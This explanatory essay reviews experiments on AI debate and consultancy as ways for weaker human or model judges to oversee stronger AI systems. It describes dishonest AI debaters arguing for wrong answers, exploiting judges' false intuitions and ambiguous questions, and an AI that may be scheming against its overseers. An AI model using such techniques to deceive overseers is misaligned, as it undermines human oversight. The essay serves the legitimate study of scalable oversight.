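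The debate about Pashkov shows what the judges had to do. The honest debater quoted a passage in which the authorities have arrested two Cuban agents and found a cache of arms, and the Cubans complain that a "fat little Russian" framed them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge put 70% on the wrong answer, complaining that the honest debater's evidence hadn't mentioned arms. The honest debater correctly replied that it had, quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, and pointed out that the conversation about disturbances came earlier in the story. The judge apologised for the misreading and finished at 99% for the right answer. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to the same question, the judge did not reach the right one.

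Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). The result was barely significant (p = 0.049) after allowing for differences between judges. The comparison was also not fully randomised, because debates began in February 2023 and consultancies only in June, when participants had more experience of judging but little of consultancy. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as right.

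Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0. Under the study's logarithmic scoring, judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Answering 50% immediately earns −1, so consultancy judges would have scored better on average by doing that without speaking to the consultant. Debate judges were also better calibrated, but still overconfident when they were most certain. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

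The researchers also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, play the debaters and the consultant. Human judges were right in 78% of those debates and 80% of those consultancies, which is no real difference. GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. Participants found they could ask it to summarise the whole story, and it would sometimes give away the answer it was supposed to be hiding. The similar scores for debate and consultancy therefore mostly reflect how bad one 2023 model was at deceiving judges.

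Some judges did much better than others. The top two made no mistakes in a combined 36 human debates, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Part of the difference is probably luck. If the top two judged 18 debates each, a judge with a true accuracy of 84% would have about a 4% chance of a perfect record, and up to 19 judges could have achieved one.

In 46% of the mistakes that judges made in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition. One mistake can have several causes. In a third of the mistakes, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could answer the point that had persuaded the judge. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait another round then,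 which would be easy to do. The percentages come from only about 25 mistakes, so small differences between them mean little.

### If the adviser is usually right

Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Because judges were right 60% of the time with a dishonest consultant and 74% overall, they must have been right about 88% of the time with an honest one, assuming an even split. The formula for consultancy accuracy then gives

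$$0.88q + 0.60(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the share of cases in which the adviser is right. At $q = 0.9$ this comes to 85%, slightly above debate's 84%. The two methods tie when $q$ is about 0.86. Debate's ten-point advantage in accuracy therefore depends on an adviser who is wrong far more often than most people would tolerate.

Overall accuracy does not show differences in the kinds of mistakes judges make, however. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and debate judges are equally accurate whichever side is right.

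| Method | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | Right answers rejected (of 900) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always believe the AI | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Consultancy | 40 | 108 | 85% |
| Debate | 16 | 144 | 84% |

Compared with consultancy, debate stops 24 more wrong answers but rejects 36 more right ones. That trade-off would be bad for questions about film trivia but good for deciding whether a model has sabotaged code. Debate scores higher at any value of $q$ on the measure of honesty incentives that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed. With these success rates in place of the judge's stated probabilities, the measure is $\ln(0.88/0.40) \approx 0.79$ for consultancy and $\ln(0.84/0.16) \approx 1.66$ for debate, so an adviser loses about twice as much by lying in debate as in consultancy.

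The calculation assumes that judges behave the same way whatever $q$ is. Judges who knew their adviser was right 90% of the time would presumably trust it more, which would raise their overall accuracy but also lead them to accept more lies.

### AI debaters with human and model judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the stories from judges but used large language models (LLMs) for all the debating. Their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo with *best-of-16* selection. The model drafted sixteen versions of each argument, and another copy that hadn't seen the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, and the researchers limited both debates and consultancies to 900 words in total so that neither format had an advantage in length.

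The researchers began with 30 paid annotators and kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed with other people's and who explained their verdicts well. They did not select for correct answers, since a real overseer wouldn't know them. The final test produced 953 human verdicts on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo also served as a judge, without access to the story.

| What the judge had | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
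|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | about 89% | 92.5% |

Human judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, the same gain as in Michael and colleagues' study. The 60% accuracy without help is less directly comparable, because it comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. The 89% is Pang and colleagues' figure for the whole HARD subset, and Khan and colleagues expected readers to do better than that on the clearer questions they had chosen. The sample had only 47 questions, but earlier batches gave similar results, with human accuracy between 86% and 92% when judges read finished debates. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the researchers.

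The model judge scored 12 points below people in debate and 24 points below them in consultancy. It favoured longer arguments and sometimes changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, occasionally with more than 98% confidence. It also sometimes accepted quotations the system had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old, so these figures are poor estimates of how a current model would judge. But in 2026, Carro and colleagues still found that debate helped people where it did not help weaker models.

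### What more persuasive debaters do

Khan and colleagues also tested whether better debaters make the truth easier to find, which is the central hope behind debate. They ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection and revision, and ranked them with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Stronger debaters were more persuasive on both sides, but gained more when defending the right answer. When copies of the same model debated each other on new questions, the model judge was more accurate when the debaters had a higher rating. The pattern held for three judge models.

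In consultancy, by contrast, more selection for persuasiveness made consultants better at defending wrong answers than right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that the models' normal training had already made them good at defending right answers, which left more room for improvement on wrong ones.

According to Michael's talk, the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Together with its 54% accuracy, this implies that it accepted roughly 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones. The consultancy half of this result is therefore weak evidence of how a careful judge would respond to a better liar.

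There is less evidence that people benefit from stronger debaters. Michael and colleagues' judges did somewhat better with human debaters than with GPT-4 (84% against 78%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Khan and colleagues' human judges were less accurate with debates by two weaker models than in any of the GPT-4 experiments. But the two weaker models produced very similar results with people, even though model judges had rated one far above the other. The researchers took this as a sign that different things persuade people and models, which matters to anyone who plans to train debaters on a model's verdicts and then show the results to people.

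### Confidence and mistakes

In Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges were underconfident. Discarding every verdict with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. A human overseer could therefore set aside uncertain cases for closer study and rely on the rest. But the interface didn't accept confidence above 95%, and Michael and colleagues' judges had been overconfident at the top of the scale. The model judge was overconfident throughout.

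Combining several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Khan and colleagues did not establish whether this compensated for the judges' own mistakes or for the uneven quality of the debates.

The two studies classified their judges' mistakes in similar ways. The table shows the share of wrong verdicts to which each problem contributed.

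| Problem | Debate: Michael and colleagues | Debate: Khan and colleagues | Consultancy: Michael and colleagues | Consultancy: Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side used evidence badly | 46% | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Judge was inattentive | 38% | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| False intuition misled the judge | 29% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 21% | 26% | – | – |
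| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | – | 52% | 74% |

In consultancy, the usual problem was that the judge had to ask for evidence without knowing what existed. If the consultant produced none, the judge couldn't tell whether the consultant was being honest or hiding it. In debate, the opponent had a reason to find that evidence, and the most common failure was that the opponent chose a poor quotation. Both research teams concluded that better debaters might fix this. But better debaters would also be better at misleading the judge, and neither study could show what the best possible dishonest debater would do.

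### Why the later studies found a benefit

The early and late experiments differed in many ways, and none varied only the judge's access to the story. Michael and colleagues give three explanations for why their results differed from those of Parrish and colleagues. Their debates could always continue for another round, which put pressure on debaters not to lie. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also depended entirely on the debaters for information about the story, whereas the earlier judges could learn something by skimming it.

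Later work makes the first two explanations look weak. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds and still found a benefit, and people did equally well without asking questions. Their model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to debate the same kind of question and found equal accuracy with one and two turns. Those tests of length used model judges, so they don't rule out an effect on people, but they make it less likely that the 2022 debates failed just because they were short.

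Hiding the story matters more. In 2022, judges who had only 90 seconds with the story and no debate already scored about 68%, which left the debaters less to add. Without the story, people scored 60% in Khan and colleagues' test, and Michael and colleagues' judges nearly always began close to 50%.

The studies also compared debate with different things, and I think this explains much of the apparent conflict.

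In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that arguments didn't help judges who already had extracts chosen by both sides. The extracts themselves did help, by about five points over the story alone. The later studies compared two opposing advisers, who supplied quotations and arguments together, with a single adviser or no help, so that gain would have counted as part of the benefit of debate.

The results for AI debaters need a different explanation. Debate between AIs gave judges no advantage over consultancy in 2023 but a clear one in 2024. Michael told Quanta Magazine that Khan and colleagues had made the models "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results." That is probably part of the explanation. But debate also beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first batch of human tests, which used the same version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues and did not select the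 best of several drafts. The model's instructions, or the choice of judges and questions, may also have mattered.

### Finding evidence or judging reasoning

A sceptic could accept these results but argue that they are about search rather than reasoning, because the debaters only had to show the judge the right lines of the source text.

The questions lend this some support. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long texts, reports that most QuALITY questions can be answered by extracting paragraphs. Readers judged that only 26% of the HARD questions needed a third of the text or more. Michael and colleagues removed the questions that readers could answer from a sentence or two, yet their debaters still revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. In Khan and colleagues' survey, 81% of the judges said they relied mostly on quotations.

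If debate works by supplying evidence, the arguments around the quotations should add little. The 2022 study found this, and Khan and colleagues found something similar with a hidden story and a model judge. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. With no quotations, the dishonest side could invent anything, as in Irving and Askell's coin toss. Neither of the later studies gave human judges the quotations without the arguments, so nobody knows how much the arguments helped them.

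If the sceptic is right, the benefit should also shrink when the judge can see everything the debaters can. Khan and colleagues found no general improvement in their trials without a hidden text. The 2026 forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the earlier evidence as mixed, with positive results especially where the judge lacks evidence that the debaters can supply.

Retrieval alone doesn't explain everything. Human consultants showed their judges more of the story than debaters did (5.8% versus 3.5%), yet those judges did worse. Debate helped because each side had a motive to find the lines that the other left out. Judges also had to interpret those lines. Both sides in the Pashkov debate had genuine quotations, and the decision depended on which events came first and what the invoice was for. These are small inferences, but judges got some of them wrong even with the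 evidence in front of them, as the figures for inattention and false intuition show.

The experiments are good evidence that lay judges can use debate to uncover facts that a single adviser would hide. This would be useful if, for example, an AI system had read a million lines of code and its overseer hadn't. The experiments are much weaker evidence about long chains of reasoning, or about knowledge that has no quotable source. Khan and colleagues note that a model may know things from its training that it can't easily cite, and Michael and colleagues make a similar point about an expert's intuition, which is built up from thousands of examples.

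Debates about invented stories are also easier to judge because the judge rarely starts with an opinion about the answer. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's prior belief was between 45% and 55%. Many people already have opinions about vaccines, immigration or their own field of work before a debate starts.

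## Human judges who already hold a view, alone and in groups

Experiments with hidden stories don't test judges who already hold an opinion. People tend to favour information that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias). Recchia and colleagues therefore describe the ideal judge of a debate as someone with neutral priors who doesn't know which side the AI favours. Real overseers will seldom be like that. Two studies have tested AI debate on people who already held a view, one using disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, the other using scientific developments that most people know little about. In both, people became more accurate after a debate and slightly less accurate after talking to a single adviser, but many were still wrong at the end.

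### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) drew its 68 judges from 650 people in the United States who answered a survey about the pandemic. Half of the judges held mainstream scientific views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that COVID-19 was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

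Each judge read a claim, for example that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital with COVID-19, and said whether it was true and how sure they were. They then either watched two AI debaters argue for three rounds or spent three rounds questioning a single AI consultant, which argued for a randomly assigned side. OpenAI's GPT-4o played every adviser. The AIs could cite web pages collected by the researchers, including pages of misinformation that supported the false side, but judges couldn't open the pages. At the end, judges answered again. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

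| | Right before | Right after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

The Brier score measures calibration and accuracy together. It is the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Only judges who had watched a debate scored better than that, while judges scored much worse than 0.25 after consultancy. Debate also led to fewer harmful reversals, in which a judge who had the right answer gives it up.

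Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate. The two groups were about equally accurate after debate, but judges with mainstream views did worse than sceptics after consultancy. The smaller gain among sceptics therefore doesn't seem to come from resistance to debate. The uncertainty is large, and none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.13 for the difference in how much debate helped each group).

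Two AI models also classified the persuasive techniques in the arguments. Both detected conflicting evidence in about 67% of the debates, compared with 43% to 56% of the consultancies. Emotional appeals were rare in both formats. The models detected an adviser pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% or 8% of debates, although the original case for debate relies on the honest side catching the liar in a contradiction. GPT-4o's debaters mostly answered one piece of evidence with another, which leaves a judge who can't open the sources to decide which of the two sounds better.

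The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy probably overstates debate's advantage. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges knew little more about the claims than the full group, since they began only two points higher, but they may well have been better at weighing arguments. Michael and colleagues found that judges can differ widely in that skill. Practice is a less likely explanation for the gap, because Michael and colleagues held their debates before their consultancies and still found a ten-point advantage for debate. Comparing the same 51 people in both formats would have avoided the selection problem.

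The published version of the study adds human judges on claims about climate change and reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The gap on COVID-19 claims was 10 points, so the gap on climate claims was presumably about 4.

### Little-known science

Most adults had years to form opinions about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues wanted questions that had definite answers but about which people's beliefs would be weaker. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror-image molecules, images of black holes, and supercomputers that perform a billion billion calculations per second, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each.

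Participants first chose between two opposing general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn, and answered the specific question again. Another group questioned a single Claude consultant instead. Each person judged only one topic. The researchers recruited about 690 people online for the five human experiments, told them not to look anything up, and kept the 507 who passed checks on attention and speed.

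One debate was about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The honest debater explained that the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over its territory in 1973, which kept Concorde off profitable routes across the country. The dishonest debater had to claim that the government only funded research and gave up. The rules also required each side to stay consistent with its general statement, so this debater had to deny that reliable supersonic airliners existed, arguing, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

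The rule stopped dishonest debaters from gradually changing their claims into harmless rewordings of the truth. It also forced them to defend some implausible positions, such as that nobody has ever confirmed a planet outside the solar system. Many judges did not easily see through these claims.

| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed to right | Changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
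| **Debate** | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| True general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 | 2 |
| False general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 | 2 |
| **Consultancy** | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| True general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 10 | 11 |
| False general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 6 | 7 |

The improvement in accuracy under debate was statistically significant (p = .028 after correcting for multiple tests), but consultancy had no significant effect.

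### How much the debate achieved

The debate group started almost nine points below the 50% expected from guessing, so random guessing at the end would be expected to raise its score by that much. Its final score of 57.6% is also hard to distinguish from guessing, because with a sample of 92 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%.

The way judges changed their minds is better evidence that the debates helped. Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched to the right one. Of the 38 who started with the right answer, 4 (11%) switched to the wrong one. If they had decided by coin toss, about half of each group would have switched. Under consultancy, where judges heard from a single adviser, 41% of those who started out wrong switched, as did 44% of those who started out right. Consultancy changed more minds than debate, but about equally in both directions,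 as one would expect if people tend to follow an adviser who is wrong half the time.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not, but a significant change after debate and a non-significant one after consultancy don't show that the two methods differ. Their human results include no direct test of debate against consultancy, though the published counts allow a rough one. After debate, 53 of 92 judges were right, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Comparing how much each group improved favours debate more strongly, but partly because the debate group started ten points lower.

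In the same study, two further groups, of 127 and 105 people, read debates alone and answered again before a discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, less than the 16.3 points in the headline result. Combining them with the headline group gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. I think this is the better estimate of what the debates achieved. The gain is smaller, but accuracy starts close to 50% and ends clearly above it. The gap between the combined group and the consultancy judges is about ten points. Chance would still produce a gap that large roughly one time in eight, mainly because only 80 people took part in consultancies.

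Debate also led consultancy by about ten points in the COVID-19 study and in both of the later experiments with hidden stories. Final accuracy varied much more, from 84% and 88% for the stories to 70% for COVID-19 and 59% here. The story judges could see quotations that the website had verified as genuine. The COVID-19 judges saw citations they couldn't follow up, and the judges of little-known science had only the debaters' claims. If one debater says that Concorde entered service in 1976 and the other says that no reliable supersonic airliner existed, a reader who has never heard of Concorde has little basis for choosing between them. Other differences may have contributed, since Rahman and colleagues selected their judges for quality and gave each of them about nine debates, while each judge in the newer study read only one.

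Judges with a false general belief improved by 24 points and those with a true one by less than 9, whereas in the COVID-19 study people with mainstream views benefited more. Most of this conflict disappears when both studies compare debate with consultancy. In that comparison, debate left judges with a true belief 12 points more accurate and those with a false belief 10 points more accurate. Judges with a false belief also had more room to improve. Reading 600 words of argument weakened their belief, but they were still wrong more often than right.

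The statements that judges assessed have weaknesses. Carro and colleagues wrote them from sources such as NASA and did not ask experts to check them. For example, they count it as true that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". A well-informed judge could reasonably object that printing tissue falls short of making a working heart or kidney, and the experiment would record that judge as holding a false belief. The statements also test knowledge of facts rather than the ability to follow a long chain of reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that this limits how far their results apply to harder oversight tasks.

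### Whether a correction spreads

An overseer can't hold a debate about every claim an AI makes, so it would help if one debate improved judgement on related questions. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people, who answered a question on one subtopic, read a debate about it and then answered a question on a different subtopic. After the debate about the 1970s ban, a participant might choose between two accounts of an accident in 2000. In one, the accident involved a commercial flight and disrupted the market, while in the other, a test flight crashed and showed that the technology was unworkable. Someone who now believes that supersonic airliners existed should prefer the first account.

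Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, since the second figure is close to the 57.6% accuracy of judges who answered the same question twice. But the result was not significantly better than guessing, and the difference between the two groups could plausibly range from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The whole benefit may therefore have carried over, or hardly any of it. The test also favoured carry-over, because the rules made debaters base every argument on the general belief that connected the two questions.

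### Confidence as a filter

Average confidence rose under both methods, from 57 to 73 out of 100 under consultancy and from 58 to 68 under debate, but accuracy improved under debate and fell slightly under consultancy. The worse Brier scores after consultancies about COVID-19 fit the same pattern. High confidence after talking to one fluent adviser is therefore a poor reason to trust a person's verdict.

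After a debate, confidence is more useful. Carro and colleagues found that judges in the debate and discussion experiments were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to only 75.0% and left 27.6% of the verdicts, so an overseer with 1,000 verdicts would keep 276, of which about 69 would be wrong. Khan and colleagues' story judges had reached 94% accuracy with a threshold of 75. Filtering by confidence can select the better verdicts from a group of judges, but the accuracy of those verdicts depends on how much the judges could check.

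People who were unsure before the debate seemed to gain about four percentage points more from it, but the difference was well short of statistical significance. It is still plausible that debate works best on people who are aware that they don't know the answer.

### Three judges voting

If one lay judge is right only about 60% of the time, an obvious remedy is to ask several. Suppose that three judges each have a probability $p$ of being right and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are, which has probability $p^3$, or if exactly two are, which has probability $3p^2(1-p)$. Adding these gives

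$$P(\text{majority right}) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

This is the smallest case of the jury theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) revisits for groups of AI systems.

| Each judge is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|
| 41.3% | 37% |
| 57.6% | 61% |
| 61.3% | 67% |
| 88% | 96% |

The jury's accuracy minus a single judge's is $p(1-p)(2p-1)$, so voting raises accuracy when $p$ is above one half and lowers it when $p$ is below. The gain peaks at about ten points, when each of the three judges is right 79% of the time. The 88% in the table was the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' judges, and combining their verdicts raised accuracy by about as much as the formula predicts. Judges who are right 59% of the time gain only four points from a jury of three. To reach 95%, they would need a jury of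 about 90 people for every question, all making independent mistakes.

Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three afterwards and counted each group's majority, without convening the groups to vote. These majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it (p = .028). When votes were weighted by confidence, so that one person at 90 could outvote two people at 40, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

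Carro and colleagues report that voting produced the largest gains of their multi-judge methods, at more than 19 points. But most of that gain comes from the debate. The individual members of these groups improved by 13 points, and majority voting enlarged the improvement by lowering the already low starting score and raising the final score. In the formula, when three judges each go from 41.3% to 57.6%, their jury goes from 37% to 61%, so a 16-point improvement per judge becomes a 24-point gain for the jury.

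Comparing the final accuracy of juries with that of individuals is a fairer measure of what voting adds. The researchers drew the juries from 324 people, 58.6% of whom were right after the debate. Independent voting should therefore give juries an accuracy of about 63%, which is very close to the observed 62.5%. When votes were weighted by confidence, 47 of the 72 juries were correct instead of 45, too small a difference to show that weighting helps.

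### When everyone makes the same mistake

In half of the 72 juries, most members held a true general belief, and after the debate these juries were right 83.3% of the time. In the other half, most members held a false one, and the juries were right only 41.7% of the time. People who share a false belief mostly vote in line with it. An overseer can't avoid this by choosing jurors with true beliefs, because an overseer who knew which beliefs were true wouldn't need the jury.

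Adding jurors may not help either. Suppose a debate leaves 80% of lay readers with the right answer on six questions out of ten and only 30% on the other four, perhaps because those touch on a common misconception. One randomly chosen reader is right 60% of the time. A jury of three, deciding by majority vote, is right 90% of the time on the easy questions and 22% of the time on the hard ones, which averages 62%. A jury of a thousand gets all six easy questions right and all four hard ones wrong, so it is right 60% of the time overall, the same as a single reader. Someone who knew only the 60% average for individuals and assumed independent mistakes would have expected the jury of a thousand to be right almost every time.

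Jurors can make the same mistake for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. All three members of a jury read the same transcript, so if the honest debater left out the decisive fact, none of them will see it. In that case, giving each juror a different debate on the same question would help more.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors coincide in juries of AI models. For copies of one model, Qwen3, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 on one benchmark, where 1 means that the jurors always fail together. Juries that mixed models from different developers still did worse than independent jurors would. People's errors may coincide less, since Carro and colleagues' human juries did about as well as the formula for independent judges predicts. But with 72 juries, the margin of error is around 11 points either way. A correlation of 0.5 would have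 produced an accuracy of about 59% instead of 63%, a difference too small for the experiment to detect.

Small juries are therefore worth having when each member is usually right and their mistakes differ. They protect against carelessness, misreading and bad luck, but do little against a debater who steers towards questions that most people get wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata hoped that diverse juries would help against such a debater. This experiment can't show how much diversity protects human juries, since nobody was trying to exploit them.

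### Letting the judges talk

Discussion might do better than voting, because a juror who notices a flaw could explain it to the others. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 127 people read a debate, gave their verdicts and then joined a chat room with one to three other participants. One of the researchers moderated neutrally, encouraging everyone to contribute and ending the discussion after three to ten minutes.

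| | Before the debate | After the debate | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with other people (127) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person with two AI models (105) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Discussion in groups did not measurably improve accuracy, as six participants switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. Carro and colleagues had reason to hope for an improvement, since a 2018 study by Joaquín Navajas and others found that a minute of discussion in small groups was enough to improve collective accuracy. But those groups were estimating quantities, so people with different guesses could settle on a number in between. When people must choose between two statements, they can't compromise, so discussion can help only by giving someone a good reason to change their mind. The members of each group had also read the same short debate and been told not to look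 anything up, so few of them had anything new to tell the others.

In the second version, each person entered a room with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, and saw their opening arguments on arrival. This was close to a second debate with different debaters. Nine people switched to the right answer and six to the wrong one, a difference too small to mean much.

Average confidence rose by about five points in both kinds of discussion. Anyone running a lay jury should therefore collect votes and confidence ratings before the jurors talk to each other, because discussion will raise their confidence without improving their answers.

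## Weak language models as judges

Models are cheaper to test than people, so researchers have tried them as judges on many more kinds of question, including mathematics, logic and computer code. The results are more mixed than those for people judging debates about stories hidden from them. Model judges usually do better with a debate than with a single adviser assigned to argue a random side, but often no better than when they answer alone.

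### A classifier that saw a few pixels

The first machine judge of an AI debate was an image classifier. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues trained it to recognise handwritten digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels of ink, which it did correctly about half the time. In the debates, two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had four or six. The table shows how often the honest debater won.

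| Pixels | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit first | Debate, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Lying was much harder for a debater that had to name its digit in advance. A liar committed to "8" needs pixels that look like an 8, but an uncommitted liar wins if the judge names any wrong digit. The last column is the fairer comparison with random pixels because the judge chooses among all ten digits, rather than between the two digits named when both sides commit.

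Both debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and checked how the judge would score them. The liar could search directly for the judge's errors, so this was a harsher test than asking a language model to defend a wrong answer. The successful lies were concentrated on a few digits, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let debaters reveal only inked pixels, which meant the honest debater could never show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

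This experiment provides little evidence about arguments in words. The debaters could show the judge misleading pixels but not false ones, and the judge had nothing to reason about. The experimenters also decided in advance which debater would lie, so they did not test whether training would make debaters honest.

### Nine tasks and four judges

By 2024, language models could debate in ordinary English. Kenton and colleagues tested them on 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets had an information gap, in which the hidden text was a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article or an expert's explanation of the answer to a very hard science question. The other six, which had only a capability gap, covered school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, general exam questions, exam questions with images, and the same hard science questions without the explanations.

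Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants in the main experiments. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B. Debates lasted three rounds. Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task (hidden text, visible text, and images), but whether it also beat direct answering depended on the judge and the type of task.

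| Judge | Debate against direct answering, hidden text | Debate against direct answering, same text for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges for the last column, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to make use of a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate gave judges like GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 little or no benefit. One positive result at p = 0.037 is weak evidence when four judges were tested. Debate helped when the text was hidden from the judges, but every judge did better still when it could read the text itself.

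One round of debate worked about as well as three, and picking the most persuasive of four drafts did not noticeably change the judge's accuracy. Asking the judge to reason step by step either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspected that weak judges reasoning step by step relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better reasoning.

They also read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve were logic problems, which ask what follows from statements such as "Fae is a cat". In 11 of those 12, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. Debate theory assumes that a judge can recognise a flaw once a debater has pointed to it, and here a fairly capable model often couldn't. The other twelve debates concerned common misconceptions. In six of them the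 question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer.

Stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues ranked five debaters by how often they persuaded a judge. The more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts when the text was hidden from the judge. When the judge could see everything, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and accuracy hardly changed. Khan and colleagues had found a larger effect, but they tested only the QuALITY stories, so that result may not extend far beyond hidden texts. Every debater in Kenton and colleagues' study had an advantage when arguing for the right answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill, whereas it did in Khan and colleagues' study.

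All of these judges are now several generations old. The study's most useful parts today are its comparison of the two gaps and its tests of what happens when an adviser can choose a side.

### Whether consultancy is too easy to beat

In the usual form of consultancy, the judge hears only one side, and half the time it is the wrong one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that when debate beats this baseline, it shows little more than that hearing both sides is better. Kenton and colleagues conceded the same about their own results, and wrote that a clear win over direct answering would have been stronger evidence for debate.

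Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the AI choose which answer to defend. Roger argued that this can work even if the AI could be scheming against its overseers, as long as developers train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. If true answers are easier to defend convincingly, this training will lead the AI to give true answers, whatever its own aims.

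Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, doubted that non-expert judges could provide the right incentive. Khan gave the example of an AI that can write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who sees only one argument may accept it, whichever it is, while a judge who sees both has to compare them and can pick only one. The disagreement is therefore about whether a true argument convinces a weak judge more than a false one when no one argues the other side.

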